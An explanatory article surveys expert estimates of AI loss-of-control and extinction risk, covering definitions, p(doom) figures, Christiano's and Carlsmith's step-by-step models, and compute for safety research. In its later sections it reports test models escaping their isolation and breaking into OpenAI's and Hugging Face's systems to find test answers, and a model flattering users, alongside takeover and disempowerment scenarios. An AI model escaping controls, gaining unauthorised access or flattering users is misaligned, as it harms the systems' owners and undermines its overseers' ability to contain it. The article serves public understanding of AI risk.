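# Expert estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, and proposals to reserve compute for safety

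## What the estimates are estimates of

Loss of control of AI is a hypothetical state in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing. In the last few years, researchers, heads of AI companies and forecasters have estimated the chance that AI ends in loss of control or in human extinction, and their estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. People whose estimates differ widely have often answered different questions. Some people who take the danger seriously also want AI companies to reserve part of their computing power for safety work. How large a reserve makes sense depends partly on how likely the bad outcome is, so it matters what each estimate measures.

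The estimates concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that can handle many kinds of tasks, and especially their successors. Many of the estimates are about superintelligence, a still hypothetical form of AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The numbers in this debate are subjective probabilities, meaning that each one measures how strongly a particular person expects something to happen. They can't be calculated from past cases, as insurers calculate the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. Someone who says 10% expects it about as much as they would expect to draw the only black ball from a bag of ten. Readers can't tell from the figure alone whether it rests on years of study or on a hunch. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the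 field, told CNN that people who give such figures are only reporting a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

A probability also differs from a judgment about evidence, though readers easily confuse the two. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as a tendency to deceive overseers or the ability to self-copy to other machines. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the experiments, many of which took place in artificial settings, on models released up to mid-2025. It does not mean that the risk is small, and it cannot be converted into a percentage.

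### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment leaves people alive but permanently unable to decide their own future. Existential catastrophe covers extinction, disempowerment, and any other permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control concerns who directs the AI systems, and it can happen with or without deaths.

Suppose a doomsday cult has an AI system design a virus that kills everyone. No one would have lost control of the AI, which did what its users told it to do. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Nielsen (2025) argued that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential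 risk. A person could consistently put the chance of an AI rebellion at zero and still give a high estimate for extinction.

Suppose that AI systems seize data centres, power stations and arms factories, defeat every attempt to switch them off, and then leave people alone. Everyone survives, perhaps in comfort, but people have lost control for good, and their decisions hold only as long as they don't interfere with the systems. A forecaster would count this case when estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, but not when estimating the risk of extinction.

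Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, counts situations in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Its glossary has a slightly different test, that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many such definitions and found no consensus. The broadest it quotes, from a bill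 by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would include an AI system that merely acts contrary to its instructions, as current chatbots sometimes do.

Stix and her colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as extinction. They leave disempowerment out of the scheme because its nature is too uncertain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar change in the wider literature, from treating loss of control as a single threshold to treating it as a matter of degree. The newer view may be more realistic, but it makes forecasting harder because a probability needs a point at which the event has clearly happened. For estimates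 of catastrophe, that point has to lie at the severe end, where people cannot get control back.

Loss of control is easy to confuse with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Uuk and colleagues note that a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals will stay controllable, but that developers might also keep a misaligned system under control with enough safeguards. A forecaster may therefore think that misaligned AI is very likely and that loss of control is much less likely.

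### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of AI without any AI system fighting them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario that is mostly of the passive kind.

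Their argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so businesses need humans as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers.

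If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI make the decisions. As wages fall, people also lose influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. All of this can happen without a plot by the AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities, and each step can look sensible to the person who takes it.

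Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem, using one institution to fix another would only move it. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Companies that gain from replacing humans would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

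The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People might be richer than they are now, while almost all economic activity took no account of what they wanted. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative version as an enormous loss of human potential. A reader who does not share that judgement would not count it as a catastrophe, and so would give a lower estimate even if they accepted all the same predictions.

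*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. This assumption matters because if AI stalled before it could replace most workers, people would keep the bargaining power they lose in the scenario. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues also matters for safety spending. Every AI system in its scenario may do exactly what its owner asks, so research that makes individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent that outcome.

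### P(doom), and what it leaves out

People usually combine these possibilities into one figure, which they call p(doom), after the mathematical notation p(x) for the probability of x. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. For years, the forum's readers and AI researchers used the term as shorthand and as something of a dark joke. It reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

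"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome, cover the same period and are conditional on the same assumptions. The period matters because the chance of extinction within ten years cannot be higher than the chance within a hundred.

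A conditional estimate assumes something first, for example that somebody builds superintelligence. An unconditional estimate has to allow for the chance that nobody does. The two are connected by a simple rule:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe if no superintelligence) × P(no superintelligence)

An imaginary forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. Conditional on it being built, she gives a 30% chance of permanent loss of control soon afterwards, and in half of those cases nobody survives. She ignores every other route to catastrophe. Her unconditional figures for loss of control are therefore 24% by 2100 (0.8 × 0.3) and 15% by 2045 (0.5 × 0.3). Her figures for extinction are half as large, at 15% if superintelligence is built, 12% by 2100 and 7.5% by 2045.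 All of these figures follow from the same beliefs, so if a journalist asks for her p(doom), she can honestly answer with anything from 7.5% to 30%.

### Paul Christiano's numbers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, published a short post, "My views on 'doom'", because people kept confusing his various estimates. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the full breakdown and turns it into diagrams.

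| Outcome | Probability | How the figure breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% that AI systems built by humans take over; 7% that those systems do not, but smarter AI that they build does |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

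Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete. The rows can't be added up because the first two both include the 11% in which a takeover kills most people. The middle row is his estimate of the chance that more than half of humanity dies, although people often quote it as the chance of extinction. Christiano clarified this under the post and said he had been imprecise in treating the two as nearly the same.

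The time horizon is also unusual. The estimates in the second and third rows cover a period that starts when somebody builds powerful AI, and the post gives no date for that. Estimating the chance of mass death by 2050 therefore requires a separate forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrived in 2045, half of Christiano's ten-year window would fall after 2050.

His figures already allow for people trying to avoid the worst. In the discussion, he guessed that without those efforts the 15% risk of takeover by systems that humans build would rise to about 50%. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He also warned that "no effort" is a vague condition, because it is hard to say whether a company's ordinary caution about its own product counts as effort. That vagueness matters for decisions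 about safety spending, because the gap between 15% and 50% is one rough guess at what all efforts together achieve, and it does not show what an extra unit of effort would add.

In one post and the comments below it, Christiano gave figures of 15%, 20%, 22%, 46%, 50% and 80–90%. Six weeks earlier, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had listed him at "10 - 20%" alongside other people's figures. That range roughly fits his numbers for takeover and for mass death, and only the broadest outcome gets 46%, so he had not necessarily changed his mind in between. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

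The breakdown is more useful than the total for deciding what to do. Research on keeping AI systems under human direction bears mainly on the 22% for takeover. It would do less to prevent wars fought with new weapons, and probably even less to prevent a dystopia that humans build with AI systems they control.

### Compute, and the research that uses it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A common measure is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Researchers also count individual calculations, called floating point operations (FLOP).

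In training, a model learns from data through repeated small adjustments to the numbers inside it. The first stage, pre-training on very large amounts of data, takes the most compute, and post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour. Inference means running a trained model to get an output, such as an answer to a customer's chatbot question or code for an engineer inside the company. A model can solve harder problems if it gets more compute for intermediate steps before it answers, so demand for inference grows with the difficulty of the work as well as the number of users.

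Capability research is meant to make models more able, and includes training larger ones. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list of topics, includes evaluating systems, assessing the risk of loss of control, and verifying that a finished system works as specified. Safety research needs both training and inference. For example, a team might train a model to deceive, then run it thousands of times to test whether the team's methods detect the deception.

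Some work serves both safety and product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. This brings the model's behaviour closer to what people want and makes it a better product. Nielsen argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On his view, some of the compute that a company counts as safety spending could raise the risk.

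The safety share is the fraction of compute that goes to safety research. Like a probability, it means little unless we know what it is a fraction of. Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and 40% for research of every kind. If it gives a tenth of its research compute to safety, the safety share is 10% of its research compute and 4% of all its compute.

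## The numbers that prominent people have given

People who publicly estimate the risk from AI rarely specify all three of the outcome, the time period and the conditions. Here are thirteen of the best-known estimates, roughly from highest to lowest, with whichever of these details the speakers gave.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2025 | near certainty, no percentage | everyone dies | if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
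| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | over 50% by his own reasoning; 10–20% after weighing other people's views | "existential threat" | none given |
| Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 50% | everyone dies | if somebody builds superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
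| Alex Turner, former Google DeepMind researcher | October 2026 | one in three | extinction or a derailed civilisation | reports differ on the period |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | "turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
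| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Scott Aaronson, theoretical computer scientist | October 2026 | 5–50% | depends on the definition of doom | none given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | 2024 | under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none given |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | the end of the world | by 2030 |

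IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage, but other people have attributed figures to him. A critical essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, puts his estimate for an AI takeover at more than 98%. Hinton once attributed 99.999% to him. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that number as an insane degree of confidence. The title's claim is also conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so Yudkowsky's overall estimate would depend on whether he expects governments to stop companies from building it.

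The quotations from Kokotajlo and Bengio in the table come from a page on the same website, If Anyone Builds It. The page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, objects to single figures altogether. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. The two would disagree completely about whether safety spending is worthwhile.

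Some of the figures are old. Bengio gave his 20% in 2023, and IBTimes Australia's account of his recent warnings, such as his testimony to Canada's House of Commons in March 2026, includes no number. The book's website still quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, from 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." People's estimates can change a lot in a few years. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years.

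LeCun's figure comes second-hand from TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. More recently, according to Axios, he wrote that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This does not confirm the earlier figure, because someone who put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 1% could say the same of an AI risk of 0.1%, ten times LeCun's earlier ceiling of 0.01%. At the other extreme, Axios reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while TechRadar reports it as 99.999999%. These estimates imply survival chances of one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, respectively.

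### Ranges, midpoints and reporting

Irving gave 50% because he thinks anyone can know very little about the risk, not because he judged the odds to be even. According to *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report by the Ukrainian news site Glavred, he had concluded some years ago that the risk lay between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it further. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted the same range in 2023 but left it as a range, so Irving's single figure does not show that he is the more certain of the two.

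Aaronson, by contrast, gave a range of 5–50% because he said the answer depends on how doom is defined. His broadest definition covers every way humans might doom themselves in which AI is one of the causes. The range would therefore stay wide even if he were sure what would happen.

News reports can also change an estimate. After Turner spoke at a conference in India in October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reported that he gave a one-in-three chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, and that he called this an intuitive assessment. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reported the same talk as a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. This version makes the claim much stronger by leaving out the derailment of civilisation and adding a deadline.

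### Hinton's several figures

Hinton has given roughly the same numbers since 2023, but the outcome and the period they refer to have changed. In June 2024 he took questions from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He said he thought the existential threat was above 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. His estimate was 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew.

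The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* cites that range as his estimate for human extinction within three decades. In an April 2025 interview that Fortune reported, he applied it to AI systems taking control from people, which need not kill anyone, and called it a "wild guess". In autumn 2026 he gave it for "catastrophic harm", in the wording of NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

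On 9 September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he, too, put the odds of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton answered that nobody knew how to estimate it, but that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He was accepting someone else's figure, which is a weaker commitment than volunteering it. Still, the claim was more alarming than most of his earlier ones because it concerned extinction within ten years.

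In the same interview, he said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In October, he told the *Guardian* that the chance of extinction in the coming decades was 10–20%, the same range he had given two years before, although one would expect the estimate to rise when there is much less time to prepare.

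Hinton's reason for giving numbers may explain why his estimate has stayed stable. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports him telling the *Guardian* that he was only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not predicting anything. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. If he chooses the number for that purpose, its stability is weak evidence of whether his fears have grown. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists the same week in calling for a global body to contain AI.

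### Counting the same opinion twice

Forecasters distinguish between an independent impression, which is what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning alone, and an all-things-considered view, which also takes into account that other people disagree. Of Hinton's two figures from 2024, the one above 50% is an independent impression and the 10–20% is an all-things-considered view.

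The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for a person's own decisions, because the people who disagree may have noticed something. It is a poor ingredient for an average. Suppose Ann's own reasoning leads her to 60%, while Ben and Cal each arrive at 6%. The average of their independent impressions is 24%. Ann thinks that Ben and Cal are as likely to be right as she is, so she adopts the average and tells a journalist 24%. Ben and Cal take no account of anyone else and say 6%. The journalist then averages the three answers:

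(24% + 6% + 6%) / 3 = 12%

This is half the figure that the three impressions support, because it counts Ben's and Cal's opinions twice, once in their own answers and once in Ann's. Her own reasoning has a weight of one ninth instead of one third. The error gives more weight to people who are less influenced by others.

If everyone defers, readers can't see how much the experts disagree. If Ben and Cal had also adopted the group's average, all three would have said 24%. The journalist's average would be correct, but the story would describe three experts who agreed, when their own judgements differed by a factor of ten.

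The public figures between 10% and 25% include those of Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Elon Musk, who have heard one another's numbers for years and may have been influenced by them. Hinton remarked in the April 2025 interview that he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk. Most speakers don't say whether their figure is their own impression or takes other people's views into account, although Hubinger's phrase "I personally think" suggests the former. Similar numbers from people who follow one another's views are weaker evidence than if they had been reached independently, but the published statements don't show how much weaker.

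### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure

These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the posts at length.

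Coxon gave no probability, but Hubinger did in a reply. He said that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low but was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

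Some reports merged the two statements. 凤凰网, relaying a *Business Insider* article, credited Coxon with Hubinger's judgement that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. The statements cover different periods, since Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030 and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Coxon was also describing what his colleagues believed could happen, while Hubinger was giving his own probability that it would.

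Other insiders supported them. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

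Two months later Christiano gave a series of public lectures on the danger. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover as about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This estimate has hardly changed since 2023, when he guessed about 50% under nearly the same condition, that no efforts were made to prevent a takeover. His lower 2023 estimate of 22% allowed for such efforts. His view of the timing has changed far more. He now thinks that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027.

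Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offers another explanation for the shock. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

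Amodei responded within days by calling for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Donald Trump called the fears a "hoax". Huang told CBS News there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. Huang plainly meant to reject the whole idea, but taken literally, his statement and Hubinger's could both be true, since Huang's covers only the first four of Hubinger's ten years.

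### Who gets asked

Collections of estimates tend to leave out people who think the risk is negligible. bardoonii, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum who gathered figures from podcasts about AI safety, conceded this when another user raised it. Sceptics such as LeCun rarely appear on those podcasts, and when they do, they dispute the premise instead of giving a number. The list on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book draws from an even narrower group, because every researcher it quotes had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

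The middle of any list of expert estimates, including the table above, depends heavily on who compiled it. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Five people are too few to represent the whole field, and an editor who wants a lively article has reason to choose people who disagree. Experts can also hold definite views that are hard to express as a percentage. After Coxon's resignation, the AI researcher Toby Walsh went through the usual doomsday scenarios and judged the most likely to be a slow one in which AI hastens humanity's self-destruction, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*

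### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports the investor Michael Burry's two cynical explanations for AI companies' warnings. Either progress has slowed and the companies want an excuse, or they are advertising the power of their products to raise their valuations before going public. People outside the companies can gain from alarm too, for example by selling a book about extinction or raising money to prevent it.

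Burry's theory doesn't fit Coxon well. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he would gain nothing from a higher valuation. This makes his sincerity more credible but doesn't make him a better forecaster. He had worked there for only four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

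Hubinger's case is less clear because he still works at the company. Saying publicly that it has no plan for controlling its future product would normally discourage investors, but it also implies that the product will be immensely powerful, which appeals to some of them.

Among those who give reassuring estimates, Huang has the most obvious interest, since his company sells the chips that AI developers use. Hinton told NDTV that people like Huang have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. Huang, in turn, complained that Hinton's number isn't scientific just because it comes from a scientist, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton himself has called his figure a gut feeling. But Huang's objection counts at least as much against an estimate of 0%, which claims complete certainty about a technology that does not exist yet.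 LeCun also had a stake, since he worked for Meta, an AI developer, when he gave his figure of under 0.01%.

Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book on AI and extinction, marks a conflict of interest for anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI. This rule covers Amodei but not Hubinger, an employee, or Huang, a supplier. It also doesn't show whether a conflict would raise or lower someone's estimate. The head of an AI company may gain if people believe its technology could change the world, but lose if frightened governments restrict it. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their words for the press. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, admitted to something similar when he explained why he didn't publicise his estimate,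 which was above 50%.

A speaker's interests are a weak guide to whether their number is too high or too low. Bengio, an academic, said 20%, and Amodei, who runs an AI company, said 25%. To judge whether either figure is reasonable, readers need to know how the speaker arrived at it, and most of these speakers have never explained that.

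## Estimates built by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps

Few people who publish a probability of catastrophe show how they reached it. Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He split one path to catastrophe into six premises. If all six are true, misaligned AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and then multiplied the six probabilities.

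| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, advanced AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
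| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new values for the premises. He was unsure of the numbers from the start. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His estimate covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions. It excludes the danger from people who use obedient AI for terrible ends.

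### Building the systems

The first premise concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. They also understand the consequences of gaining or losing power over people.

In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would build such a system within fifty years, because some necessary ability might turn out to be extremely hard to develop, as with brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). Carlsmith thought it plausible that neuroscientists were less than halfway to that goal after half a century of impressive progress. The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed the report, gave the first premise a 10% probability. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*,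 gave it 85%, partly because sceptics could no longer name specific obstacles that AI had yet to overcome.

Developments since then support Soares's view. AI systems have made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, and they can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software without help. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that their companies believe they are close to automating AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A repeat of Carlsmith's exercise today should give the first premise a probability close to 100%.

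The second premise uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and factories can only make flammable ones, factories have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise was whether AI has to make plans to be useful. Companies might instead combine many narrow tools, none of which pursues a goal of its own. But he thought planning would help with many tasks people want done, and might emerge as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated.

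Companies now deliberately build AI systems that can plan, and they compete to improve them. According to the employees' statement, every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A different kind of AI could still overtake these systems, but the 80% estimate looks too low.

If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their original values, the estimate nearly doubles:

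0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

A person could therefore move from 5% to about 10% without becoming more pessimistic about how AI systems will behave. Even 9.9% may be too low on Carlsmith's own reasoning. He gave the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and researchers will have had much less time if the systems arrive decades before 2070.

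### Making them safe

Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a capable system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But the third premise concerns only the situations a system will actually meet, and developers can limit what the system is able to do, monitor it, and train it hard against any power-seeking they observe. They also have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system that might act against them. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, gave the premise a probability of 15% because he found it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power.

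Soares thought this far too hopeful. If engineers discover that a system is planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans disappear, they may have removed only the signs that their tools can detect. He also expected that somebody would deploy a system even if it had little surface appeal. For example, if a hostile state had stolen a copy and was already using it recklessly, the developers might decide that releasing it themselves was less dangerous. Carlsmith replied that company leaders who saw literal plans for mass murder would do much more than order another round of training, though he was less sure how they would react to subtler signs.

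Recent models provide evidence for part of this premise. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released even though training on human approval had led it to flatter users. That supports the claim that flawed systems can look good enough to deploy. However, flattery is very different from seeking power, and the case doesn't show how hard it would be to train a system not to seek power. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence for the premise.

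### Seeking power

The usual explanation for why an AI system might want power, even if nobody built it to, is instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to acquire money, access and influence, because these help with almost anything. Thorstad (2026) examined the leading defences of this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and concluded that none of them establishes a version strong enough for the argument. Even if power is useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

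Carlsmith's premise requires only that some of the systems that many companies and governments deploy, with varying degrees of care, behave this way. His reasons for doubt were mostly practical. He expected people to learn from earlier, smaller failures, some systems to be too limited to do much harm, and companies to try hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* explains that they were looking for the answers to the test. The incident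 bears directly on this dispute because it is an example of instrumental convergence on a small scale. The models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers as a means of passing a test.

The circumstances of the incident make it weaker evidence for the premise. OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and the test called for hacking, so an attack was closer to the assigned task than it would be for a model answering customers' questions. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), whereas the premise is about deployed systems. Security teams at both companies noticed the activity and stopped it. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously, and not trying to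 break things.

The scale of the breach was also far below what the premise requires. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Observers described it to him as the first real-world case of loss of control, though not a permanent one.

The incident should surprise readers who doubted that AI systems would ever take power as a means to something else, and they should raise their estimates. Carlsmith's 65% should probably move less, because he already expected early failures and hoped that people would learn from them. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. If developers learn from an early failure, it could even make a trillion-dollar one less likely.

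### From damage to disempowerment

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Covid-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, and American society survived. People would have many chances to fight back between a trillion-dollar disaster and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the probability that such a disaster would lead to disempowerment at 20%. He expected rival AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computer chips to help.

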